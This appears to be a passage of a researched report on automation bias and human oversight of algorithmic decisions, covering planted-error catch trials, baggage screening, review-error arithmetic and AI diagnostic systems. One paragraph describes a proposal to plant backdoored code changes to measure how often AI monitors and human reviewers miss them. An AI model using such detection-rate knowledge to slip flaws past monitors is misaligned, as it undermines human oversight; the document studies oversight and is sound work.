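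Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. The instructions described the AIs in different words as well as different numbers. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75% and 85%, and that the words mattered more, if anything did. If so, an organisation could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. In a later fact-checking experiment, AI information reduced people's effort too little to justify hiding it from them. This is another reason to hesitate before weakening a tool on purpose.

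### Do people notice that a tool is poor?

A weak tool can keep people alert only if they realise it is weak. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study had the tool's accuracy figure in their instructions and eight practice cases to test it on. Many people who use risk scores have no accuracy figure and no practice cases.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied a tool much like the one in the parole example. They built a program to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. It was about as accurate as the risk assessments American courts use. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, such a program rates the first as riskier only about two times in three. The 554 participants, members of the public rather than judges, each estimated the risk for 25 defendants, either with or without the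 program's prediction.

The program helped people make more accurate predictions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people without it averaged 0.756 and people with it averaged 0.786. But the program alone scored 0.807, and fewer than a quarter of the people using it scored higher. The program did better on some participants' sets of defendants than on others, but participants' ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to how well it had done. People who were more confident in their own predictions tended to be less accurate.

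These participants would have had difficulty judging the program because they never learned what the defendants went on to do. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes a larger experiment that addressed this. In it, 1,156 people predicted the behaviour of defendants and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Some participants learned the outcome after each of their 40 predictions. Others saw an explanation of the program's prediction, or had to make their own prediction before seeing the program's. People could not reliably judge the program's accuracy in any version, or adjust their reliance on it to match. Even with feedback on outcomes, people using the program were not reliably more accurate than people without it.

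People were most accurate in both settings when they made their own prediction first. Zerilli and colleagues suggest the same procedure for judges, but note that it comes close to telling judges not to use the program. They also mention that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires judges who use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, to receive a list of warnings about it. They are unsure whether such warnings work.

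People do sometimes tell good advice from bad, but not very well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering questions on which an AI model had low confidence adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Liang, Sloane and colleagues had more success in three experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm* (2022). They told people the algorithm's accuracy and gave them feedback on their own accuracy, and this direct comparison encouraged people to rely on the algorithm selectively. Green and Chen's participants weren't given a summary of both accuracies, which may explain some of the difference in results.

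The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how its call workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a program gave the workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. A technical fault made some of the information behind the scores wrong, often because the program recorded zeros where it should have found a history. The researchers could later calculate the correct scores and see what the workers had done.

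Workers often made up for the errors, though they were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of reports with underestimated scores led the agency to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigations. For reports labeled highest-risk, workers were supposed to investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it.

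The hotline shows that people can correct a faulty tool, but not that the faults made them more alert. The study has no comparison group of workers whose scores were all correct, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success largely to the fact that they had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Newer workers might not do as well. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a less flattering account of the same county by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who described workers being tempted to change their own risk estimates to match the program's.

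People can also distrust a system too much. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment before deciding on pretrial release. According to Green and Chen, the assessment recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its original level. The judges were hardly deferring to the tool, but it could not add much information to their decisions if they mostly ignored it.

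### How poor is too poor?

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* summarises evidence that people's reliance on an automated aid does not closely match its quality, citing work by Wickens and Dixon from 2007 among others. People depend less on an aid as it gets less reliable, but below a reliability of about 75%, they may continue to depend on it even when they would do better to ignore it.

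This limit is a particular problem for the recruiter experiment, because its less accurate AI was right about 75% of the time. An organisation that weakened a tool further to keep people attentive would risk making it worse than no tool.

The limit varies by task and person, and depends partly on how obvious the aid's errors are. A program that occasionally gives a claimant's age as 300 will make an officer suspicious without misleading anyone, while one that is slightly wrong about income will mislead the officer without raising suspicion. Bainbridge argued for this reason that automatic systems should fail obviously. If she was right, designers may be able to get some of the vigilance they want by making existing errors easier to see, rather than by adding more.

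Whether AI assistance helps also depends on how good the person is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) followed a group of raters whose unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between two rounds of experiments. In the later round, AI assistance no longer helped them, and some forms that included the AI's judgments and confidence made them less accurate. An agency that tests a tool on trainees could therefore adopt one that worsens its experienced officers' decisions.

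A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published in 2024 and summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found a similar pattern. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. This supports giving experts a tool that is somewhat worse than they are. But the analysis compares each pair with whichever member does better alone, so a pair can come out ahead just because its AI is bad. The result therefore doesn't show that weakening an AI would improve anyone's decisions.

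These findings imply that a plainly imperfect tool is useful only under fairly narrow conditions. It has to be good enough to help the person using it, make different mistakes from theirs, and have flaws serious and noticeable enough that they keep checking it. A risk program may meet these conditions for an experienced call worker with the family's records open, but not for a new one who sees only the score.

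### The people judged by a worse tool

A weaker tool gives people more errors to catch. Suppose officers at a benefits agency catch a fifth of the errors made by an 85% accurate program. To do as well with a 75% accurate program, they would have to catch more than half of its errors and override no more of its correct recommendations than before. Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have caught enough errors, but they also rejected a larger share of the correct recommendations.

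If officers miss the worse program's errors, claimants are harmed. A claimant wrongly refused with its help could reasonably complain that the agency had a better program and chose not to use it. Antagonistic AI would be even harder to defend, since the organisation would be producing bad recommendations on purpose and relying on its staff to reject them. A risk program that is the best available is easier to defend, provided it improves on unaided judgement.

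The errors may also affect some groups more than others. When the program predicted a higher risk than people would have estimated on their own, it influenced Green and Chen's participants about 26% more strongly if the defendant was black. Participants also raised the program's estimate for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants. They seem to have been reacting partly to prior arrests and convictions, which the program had already counted. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study finding that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, but their own study found no such difference in how call workers in Allegheny County treated a program's recommendations. An organisation that wants people to distrust a tool is asking them to use more discretion, so it should check how they use that discretion.

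Zerilli and colleagues worry that even where the strategy works, complacency will return unnoticed as weak tools gradually improve. A judge who once had good reason to question risk scores may find after several updates that they are usually right, and may simply accept one at the end of a tiring day. The court could refuse the updates, but it would then be knowingly using an inferior program to help decide whether people go free. Or it could install them and plant occasional errors to keep the judge checking, a method known as catch trials.

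## Can a monitor be kept alert without weakening the system?

A benefits agency could run catch trials by taking some claims that its program recommended paying, showing the officer a recommendation to refuse them, and revealing afterwards which recommendations it had changed. If the program gets one refusal in 200 wrong and the agency adds four planted errors to every 200 refusals, the officer sees five errors instead of one.

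Zerilli and colleagues find catch trials promising but want more research on them. They group catch trials with the use of less reliable systems, because planting errors is a hidden way of making a dependable system less reliable. If catch trials keep the officer alert, they do so for the same reason that a visibly weak tool does. But claimants fare better than they would under a weak tool, because the agency knows where the planted errors are and can reverse any that the officer misses.

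Planting errors cannot make checking more worthwhile. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile only if the program got more than about one refusal in 160 wrong. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, planted errors will lead the officer to open files that the agency would do better to leave closed.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. The effect occurs even when people have unlimited time to look. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*,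 they also look at fewer of the objects in each image.

Errors in AI output can be just as rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% contained invented statements and 3.45% left something out.

The most realistic experiment is in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. Their false alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance.

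If those rates applied to 10,000 women, 30 of whom had cancer, the laboratory style of reading would find about five more cancers and send about 700 more healthy women for further tests. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But they doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder with patients they believe are real.

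A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at distinguishing correct decisions from incorrect ones, or by becoming more willing to call a decision incorrect. Only the first is a clear improvement, and most of the evidence on what happens when errors are more common points to the second. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports an experiment with 71 professional screeners. When half the bags contained a threat instead of one in eight, screeners found more threats but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to distinguish bags with threats from bags without them stayed about the same. Buser had told them the proportion in advance, but their behaviour took about 20 minutes to adjust fully. If officers are similar, a memo about the program's error rate may affect their behaviour less than encountering some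 errors.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the same trade-off on a commercial platform where people label medical images. The 290 participants got feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. The share of the other images that showed cancerous cells stayed at 20%. When 20% of the images with feedback also showed them, participants missed somewhat over a third of the cancerous cells. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, participants missed fewer but mistook more healthy cells for cancerous ones.

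Chen and Howe tested catch trials as a replacement for double reading, in which two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. One person examined each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants, mostly students, knew about the extra images and got feedback on them. In an experiment with simulated tumours, catch trials probably increased the number of targets found, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants did not get better at telling targets from background. An easier task with letters gave weak evidence that they did improve at this. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial, but they advised against one after seeing the results.

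The effect of planting errors does not seem to last. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts at a remedy, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was an occasional burst of images with many targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that airport screeners stayed sharper when threats became rare again after such a burst. But Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the benefit wore off within a few dozen images. An agency would probably have to keep planting errors for as long as it wanted the benefit.

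### False threats at the airport

Airports have planted errors for years, on a larger scale than any welfare office. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these false threats. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

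Buser analysed four years of records from an airport where the software added false threats to 2.9% of images, about 1.2 million in all. She compared these records with the results of 1,194 covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited object through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the object in 79.5% of the covert tests. Those who did well on false threats also tended to do well on real objects, although screeners caught false threats more often than real objects.

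These records show that planted threats can measure a screener's performance, but not that they keep screeners alert, because Buser had no comparison group working without them. The airport's 2.9% is also far below the 44% or 50% that changed people's behaviour in most of the experiments. Some evidence suggests that smaller numbers can help. Carnegie Mellon University describes a video surveillance simulation in which people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 appeared.

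Regulators have also tried to protect screeners' attention with breaks. The European Union limits continuous screening to 20 minutes. However, the 71 screeners in Buser's study performed as well after an hour as at the start, with or without breaks, although those without breaks reported more distress. In a four-month field study, detection declined during long sessions only when images came quickly. Bainbridge's half-hour limit therefore does not seem to apply to people who must decide on every item.

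### Measuring what a reviewer misses

An agency normally knows which errors its officers caught but not how many they missed. It can estimate how many they missed by planting errors. Suppose it plants 50 wrong refusals and an officer catches 30 of them, or 60%. Over the same period, the officer finds 90 genuine errors. If the officer catches genuine errors at the same rate, there were about 150 of them (90 / 0.6), so about 60 got through.

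The estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 planted errors. The officer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the number of missed errors could be between about 30 and 105. Buser calculated that a moderately reliable comparison of screeners took around 100 false threats per screener, and she advises a stricter standard if a poor score has consequences. An officer who handles 40 refusals a day, 2.9% of them planted, would need about four months to see 100 planted errors.

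The estimate also depends on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best found 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. An agency that plants only wrong dates and incomes will learn little about whether its officers notice a missing document.

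Researchers are starting to test people who review AI output. *EduPanel* (2026), which describes a set of AI agents that rate teaching videos, tested whether human experts could spot errors planted in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They also did not always act on the errors they noticed, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases with planted errors and 17% of cases where the AI was right. An agency should therefore count how many planted errors its officers reverse, not how many they say look odd.

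*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies whose AI agents write much of their code. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a hidden backdoor, and publish the share that neither its AI monitors nor its human reviewers caught. It would also report how long people took to review and fix problems its agents caused. The proposal would show when human review had become a formality, but it only measures the problem and has no results yet.

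AI reviewers also adjust how much they check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked AI-written financial briefs and could look up figures in the original company statements. It looked up more figures when its instructions gave a higher error rate. It caught 32% of the planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The test doesn't directly show how people behave, but it illustrates why an agency might settle for a little checking of every file, since the first lookup caught far more defects than the second or third.

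### What planting costs

False threats take up only a small part of an airport screener's day. They took up a much larger share of the time in Chen and Howe's experiments, because the researchers wanted to change people's behaviour as well as measure it. False alarms probably create more work than planting the threats, because each one means searching a harmless bag or reopening a claim that the program had decided correctly.

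Planting cases also involves deception, but perhaps not much. The radiologists in the mammogram study had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. Chen and Howe thought a hospital could not deceive its radiologists, so they told their participants everything except which images were real. The participants' behaviour still changed. An organisation can therefore be open about the practice and keep secret only which cases are planted. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* tested a less honest method, in which researchers misled people about how many targets they had missed. It worked, but officers who discovered that their agency had done this would have good reason to ignore its feedback afterwards.

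A more practical problem is that people may learn to spot the test. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with false threats, 34% of the images looked faulty or implausible. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a purse where no terrorist would put it. This was true of 65% of false threats placed among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those placed in bags. Screeners could end up looking for these flaws instead of for weapons. They can also memorise the pictures. At Buser's airport, detection of false threats rose over the four years, and she recommends replacing some of the pictures regularly, for example 10% a year.

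A planted error can also do real harm if it isn't stopped in time. Evans and colleagues gave their mammograms invented names and identity numbers and blocked them from official reports. A radiologist learned that a case was part of the study when trying to file an abnormal finding. The agency in the opening example has a harder job, because it changes recommendations about real people. If the officer approves a planted refusal, the software must stop the letter before it reaches the claimant. If the software failed, someone would go without money because of a training exercise. Invented claimants are safer, though officers who can look people up in other records may soon notice that the claimants don't exist.

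### Accountability

Other measures leave the program's output alone and try to change how people use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, provides a useful test for these measures. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight, in its most demanding form, as stepping in when the output is wrong and trusting it when it is right, so an officer who becomes suspicious of everything meets only the first requirement.

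In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey warn in their review that this result is not conclusive, but it suggests that an agency should think carefully about what it holds officers accountable for. The Robodebt staff also had targets, but for the number of notices. An officer who is accountable only for wrong refusals can avoid blame by overturning every refusal, so the agency would have to count wrong approvals as well.

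Zerilli and colleagues suggest that random audits could have an effect similar to that of accountability in the laboratory. Paying people to find rare errors may also help, but probably not enough by itself. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for some targets improved detection of rare ones, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

### Deciding first

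A person who decides before seeing the machine's answer has their own answer to compare it with. This procedure worked best in Green and Chen's experiments. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested it with text written mostly by a language model. Trainee teachers in China read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a response and a reason for it. They saw 12 recommendations. Six were sound, and six contained a plausible mistake, such as concluding that a quiet pupil was not engaged.

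When the advice was misleading, trainees who had first recorded their own judgment had nearly twice the odds of getting the answer right, and 60% lower odds of copying the mistake completely. When the advice was sound, their odds of a right answer were about 18% lower, but this could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with both a 40% reduction and a small improvement. Yan does not treat the result as proof that deciding first is harmless.

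The possible loss matters because most real systems are right far more than half the time. Suppose people who see the advice first are right 80% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. If Yan's estimates apply, deciding first would change these figures to about 77% and 45%. Overall accuracy would improve only if more than about 18% of the advice was misleading. With a program that is wrong once in 50 cases, accuracy would fall by about three percentage points, unless the apparent loss on sound advice was due to chance. Deciding first could still be worthwhile if the program's mistakes did much more harm than the officer's, but it takes time because the officer has to decide every case in full.

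### Friction, explanations and training

Deciding first is one of several interface designs, called cognitive forcing, that make people think before they accept an answer. Others make people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared such designs with ones that only displayed the AI's answer and an explanation. The forcing designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did this best, so an agency that introduced one could expect its staff to push for its removal.

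Explanations, which should help an officer spot a bad reason for refusing a claim, are a much more popular safeguard, but the evidence for them is worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations did not help Green and Chen's participants judge the program's accuracy either. An explanation can work only if the reader has some way to check it. Without the claimant's payslips, for example, an officer who reads "income above the limit" may be reassured but can't tell whether it is true.

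Instructions alone do not prevent automation bias, but letting people experience the system's failures is more promising. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained people to use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who saw some of its rare failures during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the others. The experiment had only 24 participants.

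People who monitor a system have probably often been introduced to it when it was working well, because vendors like to demonstrate their products that way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The experiment had no group that started with a faulty AI, so it cannot show how much the good first impression contributed to the errors.

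Failure training appears to counter complacency by making people check more. But a dramatic failure in training could easily make them reject sound advice too, because a single error can greatly reduce trust.

### A second reviewer

Adding a second person may help less than expected, because people tend to put in less effort when others are doing the same task, which psychologists call social loafing. Parasuraman and Manzey report that something similar happens when two operators share the monitoring of a machine. Even reviewers who try equally hard may miss the same things. Chen and Howe cite research on searches for rare targets in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

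The effect of a second or third reviewer also depends on how the organisation combines their answers. If each reviewer independently catches an error with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Three officers who each catch 40% of errors will catch only 35% by majority vote. Epping and colleagues found this in practice: when 10% of images showed cancerous cells, students missed just over half of them individually, and groups voting by majority missed more. If one objection is enough to reopen a case, the same three officers would catch 78% of errors. But if each of them also objects to 10% of correct decisions, they would reopen 27% of those.

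Reviewers are more valuable together when they make different mistakes. The AI systems in Litvak's test together found 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best single system found 71. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, and a group of reviewers that flagged everything would find all 100.

Epping and colleagues had more success correcting the reviewers' answers than trying to change their behaviour. When nine people voted on whether each cell was cancerous, the group missed 28% of the cancerous ones. In another version, people estimated the probability that a cell was cancerous, and the researchers used the known-answer images to measure how far the estimates were too low and adjusted the other estimates accordingly. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. A benefits agency could do the same with planted claims, but it would need several officers' estimates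 for every file, and the planted claims would have to closely resemble real ones.

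## Should a system be held back until it outperforms people?

Zerilli and colleagues recommend that an organisation not deploy a system for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. They expect supervisors to defer to such a system, and argue that deference then does little harm. For example, an officer who signs every recommendation unread adds nothing, but if the program decides claims better than the officer, claimants are still better off than when the officer decided alone.

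Holding a program back until it outperforms officers protects claimants if the officers later become complacent. Nobody can predict how carefully officers will check a program after two years of using it. Claimants will be worse off if the program is worse than the officers and they don't stay vigilant, but the agency can tolerate complete complacency if the program is better. Zerilli and colleagues say that a growing number of human factors researchers have somewhat reluctantly accepted this position.

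Many familiar devices easily meet the standard of outperforming people. Drivers don't supervise an automatic gearbox, and Zerilli and colleagues put automatic headlights and early cruise control in the same class. In 2019 they judged that self-driving cars did not yet meet the standard. When an organisation automates only part of a decision, Zerilli and colleagues require the machine to outperform people only at that part.

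### Better than human is not near perfect

Zerilli and colleagues treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as one threshold, but their own examples show that a system can meet the second without meeting the first. They mention a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, while a group of 83 legal experts, almost half of them former clerks to the justices, managed 60%. A law firm would have good reason to prefer the program to the experts, but equally good reason to doubt any one of its predictions, since about one in four would be wrong.

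They suggest that if the gap between such programs and experts widens further, it will presumably not matter much whether people follow the program automatically. That is true only if people could not have improved on the program's answers. If the firm's lawyers could catch a fifth of the 250 mistakes without changing any correct predictions, their complacency would leave 50 avoidable errors per 1,000 cases, however badly they would have done alone.

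A system can be nearly perfect and still be worse than people. Suppose human drivers average one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car averaged one per 10 million, most owners would never see it fail, but it would have ten times as many fatal crashes per mile.

A system passes the better-than-human threshold when deferring to it gives better results than doing without it. It is near perfect when its errors are so few and mild that catching them hardly matters. The gearbox passes both tests, but the Supreme Court program passes only the first. Systems like that program are worth having and may still be worth checking, but their supervisors are as likely as anyone to stop checking.

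Predicting how a court will rule is a different task from ruling well, because a program that predicted the court perfectly would reproduce all the court's mistakes. An organisation that holds a system back until it outperforms people has to be sure that the system does so at the decision it will actually make.

### When does a check improve on the machine?

Whether a reviewer helps depends on more than who is better on average. Take a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of mistake do equal harm. The machine errs at a rate m. The reviewer corrects a share d of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. After review, the error rate is

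m(1 − d) + (1 − m)f.

This is lower than m only if

m·d > (1 − m)·f.

Human review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more decisions than they spoil. When a machine is usually right, the reviewer has many more chances to spoil a decision than to correct one. If the machine errs 5% of the time, the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects must be more than 19 times the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils.

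| Machine's error rate (m) | d must exceed f by a factor of | Most correct answers a reviewer can override, if they catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 20% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

The same condition shows that the better-than-human threshold is the point past which people do harm by always replacing the machine's judgement with their own. Suppose a reviewer ignores the machine and always substitutes their own answer, which is wrong at a rate e whether or not the machine is right. This reviewer corrects 1 − e of the machine's errors and spoils e of its correct answers. With those figures, the condition reduces to m > e, so the reviewer helps only if the machine errs more often than they do.

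People who are less accurate than a system can still reduce its errors by overriding it selectively. For example, an officer who is right 90% of the time might supervise a program that is right 95% of the time. If the officer intervenes only when a document plainly contradicts the program's decision, they might catch 30% of its errors and override just 0.5% of its correct decisions. The error rate would then fall from 5% to about 4%.

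Few of the reviewers in earlier sections were that selective. If people reviewed yes-or-no decisions as the education experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, catching 44% of errors and objecting to 10% of correct answers, their review would reduce errors only if the machine were wrong more than about 18% of the time. The recruiters with the 85% accurate AI weren't selective enough either. To improve on its accuracy, they would have had to correct its errors nearly six times as readily as they overrode its good advice.

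A completely complacent reviewer never overrides the machine, so d and f are both zero and the machine's accuracy doesn't change. The benefit of a useful check is lost, but a reviewer with misplaced confidence can make a good system worse by overriding correct decisions. The prevalence effect is therefore partly reasonable, because people who supervise a very accurate machine should demand more evidence before they report an error. It becomes a problem if they demand so much that they ignore clear evidence, such as the payslip on the desk.

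Mistakes seldom do equal harm. Let C be the harm from an error that the reviewer corrects and K the harm from one that the reviewer introduces. Review now helps if

m·d·C > (1 − m)·f·K.

Suppose a program gets 5% of its refusals and 5% of its payments wrong, and a wrong refusal does £2,000 of harm while a wrong payment does £200. An officer who checks refusals prevents more harm than they cause if the share of wrong refusals they catch is more than 1.9 times the share of correct ones they overturn. For an officer who checks payments, it must be more than 190 times. An officer who catches 60% of wrong refusals and overturns 10% of correct ones prevents an average of £60 of harm per refusal checked and causes £19, so the check is worthwhile even after £10 of the officer's time. If both mistakes did £2,000 of harm, the same officer would cause £190 of harm to prevent £60. An agency can therefore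 have good reason to keep people checking a program's refusals while letting all its payments through.

The condition also applies to decisions with many possible answers, such as a medical diagnosis, if d counts only the errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. The condition is then harder to meet, because a doctor may correctly reject the machine's diagnosis but choose another wrong one.

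### What happens when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned in an earlier section. It covers 370 comparisons, from 74 papers, of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. On the measures used, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

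As we would expect from the review condition, people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design on different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help.

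To raise the AI's accuracy on birds from 73% to 90%, people had to correct at least 63% of its errors, and more if they changed any correct answers to wrong ones. With hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which is consistent with what the experienced call workers in Allegheny County did.

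The loss was larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most welfare office and court decisions. Explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and much of that variation is unexplained, so the average loss of 0.23 standard deviations is a poor predictor of the loss in any particular office.

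The averages also don't include everything an organisation might want from a reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing people working with AI to people working alone makes sense where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. By that comparison, the AI clearly helped.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has since improved enough to outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, human review now does harm in more of them. A newer result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* points the same way. Participants rejected 39% of the AI's wrong suggestions and 23% of its right ones. Even if they had corrected every wrong suggestion they rejected, they would have done better than by accepting every suggestion only if more than 37% of the suggestions were wrong. That may have been the case on the low-confidence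 questions in the study, but where the AI is usually right, people who are this poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones would do better to accept its answer.

### A system that outperforms doctors in simulation

Medicine offers a current test of the waiting rule. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Lapid (2026) explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that an "orchestrator" runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and uses the results to revise its working diagnosis before ordering more.

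EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% of the time without them. In a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A version designed to save money was right in 81% of the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

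On these figures, MAI-DxO is far more accurate than a general physician, but it still missed the diagnosis in about 50 of the 304 complex cases and in one in five emergency cases. A doctor who always substituted their own diagnosis would cut accuracy on the complex cases from 83% to 36%. A selective doctor could still help, but only if the share of the system's errors they corrected (d) was more than about 4.9 times the share of its correct diagnoses they wrongly overrode (f). If doctors could solve 36% of the cases the system got wrong, overriding about 7% of its correct diagnoses would cancel the gain. The real limit is probably lower, since cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for doctors as well.

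The study was entirely simulated. The system had to request each finding, which is more realistic than a multiple-choice examination, but it worked from written case records rather than with patients. EconoTimes points out that the results do not establish the quality of treatment or what would happen to patients. Microsoft also compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. This matters for the rule because a hospital can call in specialists for a baffling case, and they are the proficient experts that Zerilli and colleagues would want the system to beat. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones.

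Another study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1, a general-purpose language model, consistently outperformed physicians on diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency department cases. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), epocrates' summary for clinicians, advises treating such models as aids to physicians until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive for care.

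That advice is sensible, but it isn't the same as waiting. A doctor who uses the system as an adjunct has to decide when to disagree with something that is usually right. If the system is better than the doctor, a doctor who always defers to it would at least diagnose better than one working alone. If the simulation overstated the system's performance, deferring to it could make patients worse off, even if it is labelled an adjunct.

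### The cost of waiting

While an organisation waits, people keep making errors that the system would have avoided. If officers get 10% of claims wrong and a program would get 8% wrong, an agency that decides 10,000 claims a year makes 200 extra errors for every year of delay.

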